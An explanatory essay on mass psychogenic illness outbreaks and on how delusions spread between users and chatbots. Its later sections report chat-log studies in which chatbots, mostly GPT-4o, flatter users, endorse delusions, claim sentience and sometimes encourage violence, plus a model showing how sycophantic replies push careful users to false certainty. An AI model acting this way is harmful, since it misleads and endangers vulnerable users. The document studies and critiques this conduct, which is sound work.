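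Because volunteers were randomly assigned to watch the actor or not, these experiments give better evidence than the questionnaire that seeing someone ill can cause symptoms. But they didn't test whether people who watched the volunteers would then develop symptoms too, and a volunteer's mild headache is much less serious than symptoms that require a night in hospital.

The size of the audience probably matters a great deal. Suppose one in 100 people who see someone ill develops symptoms. A student who feels faint in front of 25 classmates will cause an average of 0.25 new cases, and the outbreak will die out. If 1,000 people watch an ambulance take the same student away, the average is ten new cases. These figures are invented, but they show how a weak effect on each observer could produce a large outbreak when many people see the first cases. *Mass Psychogenic Illness in Haraza Elementary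 School, Erop District, Tigray, Northern Ethiopia* describes an outbreak that began less publicly. A 13-year-old girl left her class feeling unwell, accompanied by three classmates, who then developed similar symptoms. There were only 12 cases over three days, although the school may also have had far fewer than 1,000 people.

### Friends, acquaintances and susceptible people

In 1962, workers in the dressmaking department of a factory in the southern United States began to report bites from an unidentified insect, followed by nausea, numbness and weakness. The outbreak, known as the June Bug, spread until the plant shut down. The sociologists Kerckhoff, Back and Miller asked the affected workers to name their three best friends. Many named one another, but almost nobody named the women who had fallen ill first.

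Granovetter (1973) discusses this result in a paper on how ideas move through social networks. Kerckhoff and colleagues had suggested that strange symptoms would appear first in people on the margins, who are less subject to social pressure, and would spread faster once they reached people with many friends. Granovetter saw a problem with this explanation, because someone truly isolated cannot pass anything on.

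A later analysis by Kerckhoff and Back offers a possible explanation. Five of the six earliest cases were isolates if one counted only friendships. But when the researchers asked whom people ate with, worked with or shared a car with, people named these six women more often than those in any other group, so the six had many acquaintances. Granovetter argues that acquaintances are often better than close friends at spreading something new through a large group, because close friends tend to know the same people. He calls the evidence inconclusive, and six women are too few to settle the question. The researchers also asked about friendships after the outbreak, and going through it together might have affected whom people named as friends.

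The June Bug outbreak differs from the usual account of induced delusional disorder, in which someone hears the same claim for months from a person they trust or depend on. In the factory, sharing a lunch table may have been enough to pass on both the symptoms and the story that an insect caused them.

Researchers have also looked for traits that make some people more susceptible than others. Sapkota, Brunet and Kirmayer (2020), in *Characteristics of Adolescents Affected by Mass Psychogenic Illness Outbreaks in Schools*, studied 12 schools in rural Nepal that had had outbreaks of *chhopne*, or spirit possession. During an episode, children fall to the ground, writhe, shout and cry, sometimes for hours. Some behave like the spirit they believe has seized them, crawling like a snake if it is the snake god. The researchers compared 194 affected students with 190 who had never had an episode.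 Most of the comparison group were close friends of the affected students and had seen much the same events, so this was a stricter test of individual differences than a comparison with strangers.

The differences were small. Affected students were somewhat easier to hypnotise, and they more often reported physical abuse, symptoms of depression and a feeling of detachment during a past traumatic event. When all 15 factors were combined in one statistical model, neither the individual factors nor the model as a whole clearly predicted who had been affected. But judging from the published fit statistics, the model seems to have included only about 118 students, presumably because many lacked complete measurements. That is too few to detect small effects among 15 overlapping factors.

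In an exploratory analysis, 73 per cent of the students who were both highly hypnotisable and prone to detachment during trauma had been affected. But the same method classified only 61 per cent of all students correctly, while guessing "affected" for everyone would have been right for 51 per cent. Individual traits probably matter a little, but these measures don't predict well who will fall ill. The study can't show how much exposure matters, because both affected and unaffected students were exposed.

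Suggestion from a trusted figure may also help determine who falls ill and when. *The spread of mind* (Houran, Dagnall and colleagues, 2025) describes a possession outbreak among women in a Nepali village. A guru told them that a lemon held in the hand would "escape" if witchcraft was involved, and some reacted violently. Women who saw their neighbours collapse later reported similar sensations, often after someone told them it was their turn.

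### Symptoms copied from a screen

Between August 2011 and January 2012, 19 students, 18 of them girls, suddenly developed movements that resembled tics at a school in Le Roy, New York. In Neurology Reviews' *Mass Psychogenic Illness* (2018), the neurologist Jonathan Mink, whose centre saw most of the students, says he did not consider these true tics because the students felt no urge before the movements, could not suppress them and did not repeat them in a fixed form. Two of the 19 already had a tic disorder, and ten had clearly identified stresses in their lives.

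Many of the girls had posted videos or detailed descriptions of their symptoms online, and national news reports presented the illness as a mystery. Mink suggests this helped the symptoms spread, since people could see them without being in the same room. This is plausible but hard to test in Le Roy, because the students also attended the same school and could have copied one another in person.

A later wave of cases gives better evidence, because many of the patients had never met. *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (Müller-Vahl and Edwards, 2021) reports that specialists around the world began to see young people with sudden tic-like behaviour in spring 2019. Doctors call such movements *functional*, meaning they are real and involuntary but do not match the pattern of a known neurological disease. According to *Update on the Pathophysiology and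 Management of Tics*, one early report described six teenage girls who had all watched the same British TikTok creator before their symptoms began. Some made the same movements and sounds as the creator.

The strongest evidence that the tic-like illness spread through videos is that patients had symptoms that are common in the videos but unusual in Tourette syndrome. *Diagnosis and Management of Functional Tic-Like Phenomena* reports that tic specialists reviewed popular videos and found most of them unrepresentative of the syndrome. The videos showed far more swearing, throwing, aggression and self-injury than is typical, and some patients reproduced these features. This suggests copying, just as the same odd mistake in two students' essays suggests copying more strongly than the same right answer. The 32 patients in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*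 (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) had nine times as many complex movements and vocalisations as simple ones, in contrast to ordinary tics. Half of these patients were male, unlike in most school outbreaks.

Copying explains the form of the symptoms better than it explains why these people became ill. Huge numbers of people watched the videos without developing symptoms, and the clinics saw only those who did. The pandemic was also putting young people under strain. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* reports that one group of American specialists diagnosed 60 per cent more new patients with functional movement disorders of all kinds during the pandemic's first eight months. Only four of 45 such patients had tic-like behaviour, so videos of tics cannot account for most of that increase. But the first tic-like cases came before the pandemic. Most likely, stress made some people vulnerable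 and they copied the symptoms from the videos. *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* (Martindale and Mink, 2022) also discusses both influences.

Like a broadcast, a video influences people in one direction unless viewers post their own videos or respond in ways that lead the creator to show more. In Le Roy, the influence may have been more mutual, since many of the students with symptoms were also making the videos.

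### Why an outbreak is not a shared delusion

Both symptoms and an explanation for them spread in these outbreaks. The explanation varies from place to place. It was a toxic gas in McMinnville and an insect in the factory. *A case report of mass conversion disorder* describes an outbreak at a Nepali school where students had heard that somebody had murdered a young girl nearby. Symptoms and explanation can support each other. A rumour of gas makes a slight headache seem important, and the headache makes the gas seem real.

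The emergency response can become part of the same loop. People call ambulances because someone is ill, and onlookers treat the ambulances as independent evidence of danger. At an army barracks in California in 1988, medics overestimated how ill some recruits were and gave them emergency treatment. Recruits who saw this, or who saw others with symptoms, were three times as likely to report symptoms themselves.

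Yet people can have the symptoms without being sure what caused them. The McMinnville investigators asked 99 of those who had been ill what they thought the cause was. Sixty-seven blamed fumes or another toxic substance at the school, but 28 were not sure and four named something else. More than a quarter therefore had no settled belief about the cause that could count as a delusion.

Believing in the gas was also reasonable at first. *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness* (Wessely, 2000) points out that people had good reason to fear invisible chemicals after disasters such as the one at Bhopal. A student who smelled something odd, saw a teacher collapse and watched emergency crews arrive from three counties drew a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. Most people in McMinnville recovered before there was much evidence against the gas, so the outbreak barely tested how firmly they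 believed in it.

Authorities publicised the normal laboratory results, but more than a month later the local press was still reporting on people with persistent headaches who blamed the school. Some residents believed that the investigators had missed the real cause or were hiding it. Jones and colleagues do not say how many people believed this, or whether any refused to consider that they might be wrong. Some of these beliefs may have been overvalued ideas, but nothing in the report shows that they were delusions.

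An explanation for an illness can also spread among people who do not have the symptoms themselves. Jones mentions a school outbreak "by proxy", in which anxiety spread among parents and led to reports of symptoms in their children. A later reassessment suggested that the children had mostly had ordinary childhood illnesses, which their parents had blamed on a gas leak.

Mass outbreaks are therefore better evidence of how quickly a false explanation can spread, and how much public alarm helps it, than of how people become unable to give it up.

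### What ends an outbreak, and what prolongs it

Sending people home is the most obvious remedy. Jones recommends separating those who are ill, and says that most recover quickly once they leave the place where the outbreak began. In Owens's *Mass illness at a small town high school*, he recalls that everyone in McMinnville was fine over the weekend. In another outbreak, in rural North Carolina, ten teenage girls had episodes resembling seizures or fainting, typically between classes. Their symptoms mostly disappeared during a two-week holiday. Neurology Reviews reports that by then more than half of the girls had taken drugs for epilepsy, although brain recordings of four of them showed that their seizures were not epileptic.

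Dispersing a group may relieve symptoms only temporarily. In McMinnville, it stopped most of the symptoms but not the fear of gas, and students fell ill again soon after they returned to the same building. Recovery at home does not prove that an illness was psychogenic, because leaving a building also ends exposure to anything toxic in it. Nobody has compared similar outbreaks with and without dispersal, and some would probably have ended just as quickly if everyone had stayed.

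In some accounts, a calm explanation can help. Wessely tells of a physician, St Clare, who in 1787 ended an outbreak of convulsions at a Lancashire cotton mill by declaring it "merely nervous, easily cured and not introduced by the cotton". He addressed the workers' fear of the cotton and told them to expect to recover. Modern doctors have found it harder to be so direct. After 34 workers on New York's Triborough Bridge developed similar symptoms, a spokeswoman for their employer said the employer did not want to prove hysteria, because this would make light of what had happened to them.

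According to Jones, doctors who name the illness as psychogenic early on may prevent further cases and unnecessary tests, but people who feel dismissed may become angry and suspect a careless investigation. If doctors only reassure people that they are safe, Jones writes, they avoid the insult but leave the symptoms unexplained, so the worry may continue. In McMinnville, officials announced that the tests were normal and the school was safe without mentioning a psychogenic cause, and the outbreak subsided. Yet Jones told Owens in 2012 that he had also told a public meeting the cause was psychogenic, which he described as one of the most stressful things he had done in his career. The announcements and the meeting may have come at different times. A single outbreak can't show whether either helped, and Wessely complained in 2000 that doctors had very little evidence on how to manage these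 episodes.

His main concern was the minority who stay ill. If others doubt that their symptoms are real, they can prove it only by continuing to have symptoms. He quotes the physician Nortin Hadler: "If you have to prove you are ill, you can't get well." Both Wessely and Jones therefore insist that psychogenic symptoms are real, in that headaches and nausea caused by fear feel as bad as those caused by fumes.

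Repeated testing can also prolong an outbreak. Each new round suggests that the experts still suspect something, and enough tests will produce an abnormal result by chance. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. In McMinnville, investigators found traces of a pesticide inside a wall cavity. This was unsurprising because builders had used it during construction, but officials have to explain such results to frightened parents.

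Too little testing also causes mistrust. Three senior state health officials had independently suggested mass psychogenic illness before the full investigation began, but it went ahead and took more than 3,000 hours of staff time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that health professionals often feel obliged to investigate more than they think necessary because a community is so anxious. Jones advises doctors to run basic tests that can exclude a serious illness, share the results promptly, and stop testing if the patients are stable and the circumstances fit mass psychogenic illness.

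Press coverage can spread the explanation to people who have seen nothing themselves. Jones and colleagues think intensive coverage probably increased anxiety in McMinnville and may have contributed to the second wave, but its effect is hard to separate from that of going back to the school at about the same time. In Le Roy, heavy coverage may have been both a cause and a result of the persistent symptoms.

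### Is the diagnosis only a failure to find the cause?

Critics object that investigators diagnose mass psychogenic illness by default. *Mass psychogenic illness* (2019) cites a researcher named Singer, who complained that investigators measure everything they can and use this label when they find nothing. *School Fainting Episodes Blamed on Mass Psychogenic Illness*, from the indoor air specialists at IAQU, similarly remarks that some people are quick to blame a building's occupants when tests find no environmental cause.

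Jones rejects the idea that psychogenic illness can be diagnosed only by ruling out other causes, and lists features that count in its favour: symptoms that spread and fade quickly, spread by sight, relapse on returning to the original setting, and complaints that no single toxin would produce together. But he also says that every typical feature has exceptions. Some features can also mislead investigators. If they treat a high proportion of girls as a sign of psychogenic illness, they will apply the label more readily to outbreaks among girls, and the published cases will then seem to confirm that such outbreaks mostly affect girls.

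Jones also searched the literature and found few outbreaks with normal tests and minimal physical signs in which a toxic cause was confirmed but not quickly apparent. This is somewhat reassuring, but his search could find only toxins that someone eventually identified. An outbreak caused by a toxin that investigators missed might now be recorded as psychogenic.

The best reason to suspect a physical cause in McMinnville is that investigators found several dry traps in the floor drains of the index teacher's classroom. A trap is a bend in the drain that holds water to keep sewer gas out of the room, and it doesn't work when dry. Sewer gas could account for a strange smell, and perhaps for a headache and nausea in someone sitting near the drain. The school refilled the traps after the first day, so later air samples could not show what had been in the room that morning.

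The drains can't easily explain the rest of the outbreak. Gas from one classroom would not have reached 36 classrooms through separate ventilation systems, let alone people at home. The second wave came after the traps had water in them again. Leaks from the school's other waste traps, which workers pumped out only on later days, would have had to occur in several places without leaving a detectable trace, and they still would not explain why illness was unrelated to where students had been.

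Gas may still have made the teacher ill, while fear made most of the others ill. Jones accepts that the first person to fall ill in an outbreak may well have a separate physical cause, since there is not yet an ill group for the symptoms to spread from. He told Owens that at least 90 per cent of the McMinnville cases had no environmental cause. Some people were already sick, and pregnancy explained one girl's nausea. It is often better to ask how many of the cases were psychogenic than whether the whole outbreak was.

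Some outbreaks are harder to explain because possible psychological and physical causes are present together. The CDC, the US public health agency, describes one at a school where staff and parents had complained about the air for about ten years. The affected students were preparing for examinations, and other students had been setting off stink bombs containing hydrogen sulphide all week.

A British study of chemical incidents gives some idea of how often a psychogenic explanation is right. According to Neurology Reviews, Page and colleagues examined 280 randomly chosen incidents from 2007 and 2008. They looked for positive signs of psychogenic illness, such as symptoms passing between people who already knew each other, rather than relying only on negative tests. They classed 19 incidents as probable or highly probable mass psychogenic illness, 7 per cent of the total and 16 per cent of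 those in which anyone reported symptoms. These incidents were more common in schools and health care facilities, which is partly to be expected because the criteria required the people affected to know each other. By these criteria, an investigator who assumed that every unexplained complaint after a suspected leak was psychogenic would usually be wrong.

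## What do real chat logs show about who influences whom?

Investigators usually reach a clinical pair or a school outbreak after several people are already ill, so they have to rely on the memories of those involved to work out who influenced whom. Chat logs are a much better record because they preserve both sides' messages word for word and in order.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is based on the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group for such users, some had appeared in news stories, and Allan Brooks helped the researchers find participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, but two people supplied 48 per cent of the messages, and five supplied only one conversation each. Where the files recorded the chatbot's model,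 81 per cent of messages came from chats with GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in 2026.

About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half had long discussions of whether the chatbot was sentient. The influence could start with either the person or the chatbot. One person came to believe they could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another asked the chatbot to disregard reality, and the two then conversed in obscure metaphors. A third offered articles and friends' accounts as evidence against the chatbot's claims about its own sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the person that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

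### Labelling the messages

The researchers defined 28 features, or *codes*, that a message could have. A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on the codes that applied to its sender, and the researchers treated a code as present only if its score was high. A message counted as delusional if it sincerely endorsed something impossible or extremely implausible, but fiction, jokes and common beliefs such as astrology didn't count. This is looser than the clinical definition, since a single message can't show how firmly someone holds a belief or whether evidence would change their mind.

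The researchers then checked 20 messages for each code by hand, half of them chosen because the model had flagged them. The table gives the main rates, averaged across participants. It also shows how many of the flagged messages in this check were also flagged by at least two of three human readers.

| Code | Share of that party's messages | Flagged messages that readers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
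| Chatbot encourages, praises or reassures | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot summarises the user's message back to them | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

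The figure for claims of sentience looks sound. The one for grand significance is probably much too high, since readers rejected nine of the 13 flagged messages. The delusion codes fall in between, and their true rates could be higher or lower, because readers rejected some of the flagged messages but also found delusions in a few that the model had passed over. The readers' agreement with one another was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, only slightly better than the model's agreement with their majority (0.57).

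Moore and colleagues report that more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy. They counted a message as sycophantic if it had any of six features, including summarising what the user wrote and reassuring someone who is upset. A good listener also does both, so the figure overstates true sycophancy by an unknown amount.

The same caution applies to their most alarming result. Two researchers read every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of the suicidal cases. In the violent cases, they discouraged violence 16.7 per cent of the time and encouraged or facilitated it 33.3 per cent of the time. But the chatbots' replies were labelled only by the model, and in the check, readers confirmed three of ten messages that it had flagged as facilitating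 violence.

### Romance, sentience and long conversations

Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same relative position. They went on more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

The comparison shows only that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. Relative position means the fraction of the conversation that has passed, so if two messages are both at the halfway point, and 200 messages follow one and 100 follow the other, the first comes from a conversation of 400 messages and the second from one of 200. Romance and claims of sentience might prolong a conversation, or people might reach these subjects only after talking for a long time. Moore and colleagues accept both possibilities.

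They also found that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The "usual" rate includes conversations about work or recipes, so these figures alone can't show that the chatbot was following the user. In a conversation that has been romantic for an hour, both parties' next messages are likely to be romantic, whoever started it. To isolate one party's influence, researchers need to account for what the other had already been writing.

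### A model with four pathways

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) attempted this with the same 19 people's logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, first released in April and revised in October. They asked whether bidirectional belief amplification, which Dohnány and colleagues had shown only in simulations, also occurs between real users and chatbots.

Their model allows a delusional message to have an effect along four pathways:

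- from user to chatbot, when the chatbot mirrors the user's delusion
- from chatbot to user, when the chatbot's reply reinforces it
- from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones
- from the user's earlier messages to their later ones.

The model keeps a running total for each pathway. A delusional message adds an impulse of 1 to the two pathways that lead from its sender, and any other message adds nothing. Before each new message, the totals that affect its sender shrink by a fixed proportion. This is exponential decay, the pattern by which a radioactive substance loses the same fraction of what remains in each interval. If *z* is the old total, *u* the new impulse and *λ* the pathway's decay rate, the new total is

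*e*^(−*λ*) × (*z* + *u*).

The model then multiplies each total by the strength of its pathway, *β*, and adds the two results to a baseline, *α*. For a user's message:

log-odds of a delusional message = *α* + *β*(chatbot to user) × *z*(chatbot to user) + *β*(user to user) × *z*(user to user).

The equation for a chatbot's message has the same form. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Working in log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1 however many influences are added together, and adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

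Each participant has their own baselines and strengths, but all 19 share the same four decay rates. The totals reset to zero at the start of each conversation.

Mehta and colleagues first compared this model with a one-way version, which left out the pathway from chatbot to user. Users could still influence chatbots, and both parties' messages could still depend on their own earlier ones. The full model fitted the logs better, and the improvement was far above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Twice the difference in log-likelihood was 3,007.66, and about 8 would have been enough. With so many messages, though, even a small improvement in prediction produces a very large statistic. On average, across the 180,921 user messages, the full model gave what users actually did a probability about 0.8 per cent higher than the one-way model did. The chatbot's recent messages therefore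 help to predict the user's next one, but they add only a little to what the user's own history provides.

### Following one delusional message

The table gives the estimated strength and half-life of each pathway for an average participant. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for an effect to fall by half, counting only the affected party's turns. The remaining columns, calculated from these estimates, show how much a single delusional message adds to the log-odds that the affected party's next three messages are delusional, and how much it adds in total over all later messages.

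| Pathway | Strength (*β*) | Half-life (turns) | Next message | Second | Third | All later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 4.0 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

If a user writes one delusional message in a conversation that has had none, the chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional rises from a baseline of 7.2 per cent (−2.56 in log-odds) to 12.2 per cent. The chance falls to 8.1 per cent for the chatbot's second message and 7.4 per cent for its third, close to the baseline.

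When the chatbot writes a delusional message, the user's chance of writing one rises from a baseline of 5.4 per cent to 8.8 per cent, then falls to 6.6 and 5.9 per cent. Mehta and colleagues report that, in log-odds, the chatbot's effect on the user overtakes the user's effect on the chatbot by the second message. These figures cover only the direct effect. If the user's message leads to a delusional reply, that reply has further effects.

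Mehta and colleagues conclude that people influence chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influence people more weakly and for longer. But according to the formula in their paper's appendix, both effects shrink once before the first reply, so their full strengths (2.57 for people's influence and 1.27 for chatbots') never act on any message. By the first reply, the two effects are almost the same size, at 0.59 and 0.53. The chatbots' influence lasts longer than people's, but most of it is gone after two turns.

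The strength of the user's influence is also very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero, although the paper's text states that none of the four intervals does. The strength also varied greatly between participants. If it follows the bell curve assumed in the model, then for about a quarter of users, writing a delusional message made a delusional reply less likely. This could be because some chatbots pushed back, or because 19 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

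A loop requires the user and the chatbot to influence each other. The comparison with the one-way model tested only the chatbot's influence on the user, and the interval for that influence, 0.98 to 1.55, is well above zero. Surprisingly, the user's influence on the chatbot is less certain, though most people would take it for granted.

### Why the chatbot's own earlier messages matter most

The largest influence in the model is the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Averaged over the logs, this pathway added 1.08 to the log-odds, compared with 0.39 for the user's earlier messages on the user's later ones, 0.38 from chatbot to user and 0.25 from user to chatbot. For about a quarter of the messages, it multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven.

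This influence is no stronger than the chatbot's influence on the user, but it dominates because it decays slowly and the effects of closely spaced messages add up. When a second delusional reply arrives, three quarters of the first one's effect remains, and a third reply adds to what remains of both. The chatbots also added to the buildup by writing more than twice as many delusional messages as the users did, 59,822 against 27,677.

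If, in an extreme case, a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every message for a long time and the user has never endorsed it, the chance that the chatbot's next message is also delusional is 81 per cent under the model. If the user has endorsed it in every message and the chatbot never has, the chance is only 14 per cent. That would rise to only 47 per cent if the user's influence were at the top of its very wide confidence interval. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it.

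This makes sense because a chatbot's earlier replies remain in its context. They also strongly affect its later replies in ordinary tasks. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces roughly 70 to 90 per cent of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's previous responses, which were either wrong or made misleading by later information. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) calls the same problem "context pollution", in which a mistake in one reply carries over into later ones. It also reports that models can often answer about as well when given much less of the conversation, so much of this dependence on earlier replies may be unnecessary.

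An experiment by Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, comes closer to delusional spirals. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. The team then gave five other models this conversation, as if GPT-5 Instant's replies were their own, followed by test messages from Lee. Human raters scored the models' replies to these messages for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after the first 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116.

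Because the researchers chose how much of the conversation each model received, this is good evidence that a delusional history *causes* worse replies from GPT-4o. It can't show how much of the effect came from the chatbot's messages, since Lee's messages grew more delusional at the same time. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant stayed at low risk, and their replies became more protective as the history grew longer. They often took responsibility for the earlier messages and then disagreed with them. The strong influence of earlier replies in the 19 logs may therefore be due in large part to GPT-4o, which wrote most of them.

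### Does prediction show influence?

Mehta and colleagues infer influence from order in time. If the chatbot's past messages help predict the user's next one, even after accounting for the user's own past messages, their model attributes the difference to the chatbot. Economists call this *Granger causality*, after Clive Granger, who proposed it in 1969, but it can exist without actual causation. For example, a falling barometer helps predict a storm, even after accounting for the weather so far, but it doesn't cause the storm, because the drop in air pressure affects both.

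In a chat log, the topic could make delusional messages cluster even if none of them influences the next. The model gives each participant their own baseline but does not account for differences between one person's conversations. Suppose that half of someone's conversations are about cosmic secrets, and that the chatbot endorses a delusion in 50 per cent of its messages there. In the other half, about cooking and email, it does so in 5 per cent. Suppose also that no message affects the next. Across all the conversations, a delusional message will still follow another delusional message 46 per cent of the time, but follow an ordinary one only 21 per cent of the time. The gap arises only because most delusional messages come from the conversations about cosmic secrets.

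These rates are invented, but they produce a log-odds difference of about 1.2, which is larger than the 0.95 that the model attributes to the chatbot's previous message. A persistent topic could therefore explain some of the "flywheel". The same problem affects the pathways between user and chatbot, because the topic of their conversation is a common source for both, like Ann and Ben's newspaper. A baseline for each conversation would help, though topics can also change halfway through.

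A user's mood is harder to allow for. Someone entering a manic episode might ask whether an idea could be bigger than relativity. The question probably wouldn't count as delusional, because it doesn't endorse anything. The chatbot replies that the idea could be, which does count, and the user's next message announces a discovery. The chatbot's message is the first in the log to count as delusional, but the user's rising mood may have produced both the question and the announcement. Alternatively, the user might have dropped the idea if the chatbot had given a sceptical answer. The log can't show which, because it contains only the answer the chatbot gave.

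The labelling method may also create a false appearance of influence between the person and the chatbot. The language model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it. This context was needed because a reply such as "yes, exactly" endorses a delusion only if the earlier messages contain one. But a delusional message may have made the model more likely to label the messages after it as delusional.

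Labelling bias could most affect the estimated links between user and chatbot. When the two take turns, the three messages before a user's message are the chatbot's last two and the user's own last one. About 82 per cent of the chatbot's estimated effect on the user falls within that three-message range, as does about 95 per cent of the user's effect on the chatbot, but only about a quarter of each party's effect on its own later messages does. Labelling bias is therefore a better explanation for the links between the parties than for each party's effect on itself, while a persistent topic could explain either. Researchers could measure the bias by having the same messages relabelled with unrelated text before them.

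Mistaken labels can also create a false link between the chatbot's replies and the user's later messages. If the model fails to label a user's message as delusional, the chatbot's reply may still reveal the delusion by taking up the same idea. The reply then helps predict what the user writes next, even if it had no effect on the user. Purely random errors would instead make real influence look weaker, so it is hard to say whether the mistakes raise or lower the estimates overall.

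All 19 participants came to the study because something had gone wrong. A person who received a delusional reply, found it silly and closed the window had no reason to join a support group. Chatbots' influence on users is therefore probably stronger in these logs than among users in general, and the rates of delusional messages can't be used to estimate how common spirals are. The narrow confidence intervals for the half-lives are also misleading, because the same decay rates were fitted to everyone and the two people who wrote nearly half of the messages probably had a large effect on them.

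The logs also provide limited evidence about belief. The model starts afresh with each conversation, although the user remembers the last one and ChatGPT's memory feature may bring parts of it back. An influence that fades within a few messages is a poor description of a conviction that lasts for months. Frequent delusional messages suggest preoccupation, but they are weaker evidence of how sure the person was. Interviews can help. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about how their own spirals had developed. But such accounts depend on memory, the weakness that chat logs were supposed to avoid.

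Experiments could settle much of the question of what influences the chatbot. Researchers have already replayed parts of these logs to newer models, which keeps the user's messages fixed while the chatbot changes. To measure directly how much the chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, they could also delete the earlier replies, or replace them with sceptical ones, and see how much the next reply improves. The chatbot's influence on the user is much harder to test, because nobody can ethically assign vulnerable people to weeks of conversation with a chatbot that confirms their delusions.

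## How can a chatbot's agreement lead a careful person to a false belief?

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether a delusional spiral requires a careless or irrational user. Their simulated user makes no mistakes in weighing evidence, yet often becomes certain of something false. With a simulated user, researchers can also change the chatbot's replies and rerun the conversation to see what the user would have come to believe, which they can't do with chat logs.

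### A conversation in four steps

The user is trying to decide whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts undecided, with a credence of 0.5. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. The model picks it at random in proportion to the user's credence, so someone who is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 per cent of the time.
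2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a three-fifths chance of supporting the truth and a two-fifths chance of supporting the false claim.
3. The bot reports one fact. In an impartial reply, it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they have just voiced.
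4. The user revises their credence by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Chandra and colleagues compare the facts to daily headlines. Suppose that today a study has found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child has had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user has just called vaccines dangerous, a bot that can fabricate may reply that the study did find a link. A bot restricted to true statements can mention the allergic reaction and leave out the study. Both bots would have supported the opposite view if the user had called vaccines safe.

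The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 100 per cent. They counted a conversation as a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if the user's confidence in the false claim ever reached 99 per cent.

### Twelve messages from doubt to certainty

A fact that supports the false claim would turn up three-fifths of the time if the claim were true and two-fifths if it were false. By Bayes' rule, a user who takes the bot to be impartial therefore multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5 for each fact in its favour and divides them by 1.5 for each fact against it. A user who starts at even odds is 98.9 per cent confident in the claim once favourable messages lead by 11, and 99.2 per cent once they lead by 12. This arithmetic is not in Chandra and colleagues' paper, which reports simulations, but it follows from their settings, as do the table below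 and the percentages worked out from it.

With an impartial bot, only 40 per cent of messages support the false claim, and the chance that they ever outnumber the other messages by 12 is (2/3)¹², or less than 0.8 per cent. With a sycophantic bot, the share of misleading messages depends on what the user already believes.

| User's credence in the false claim | Impartial bot | Always sycophantic, truthful | Always sycophantic, can fabricate |
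|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |
| Nearly 100% | 40% | 64% | Nearly 100% |

The truthful bot is the more surprising of the two sycophants. When the user voices the false claim, this bot can support it unless both facts favour the truth, which happens 36 per cent of the time (3/5 × 3/5). It therefore finds a supporting fact in 64 per cent of such rounds, where an impartial bot would have reported one in 40 per cent. When the user voices the truth, the bot supports the false claim only if it has nothing else to report, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If *c* is the user's credence in the false claim, the share of misleading messages is

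0.64 × *c* + 0.16 × (1 − *c*).

This passes one half when *c* is about 0.71. Below that point, the conversation tends to bring the user back to the truth. Above it, the conversation on average pulls the user toward the false claim, even though every statement the bot makes is accurate. About 15 per cent of users who start from even odds reach 99 per cent confidence in the false claim.

If the bot can fabricate and is always sycophantic, half of all users spiral. Chandra and colleagues explain that the bot then gives users no information about the world. A user who first voices the false claim ends up certain of it about 74 per cent of the time, and the others turn back because they happen to voice the truth soon afterwards. Chandra and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that the result depends on the opinion the user happened to express first.

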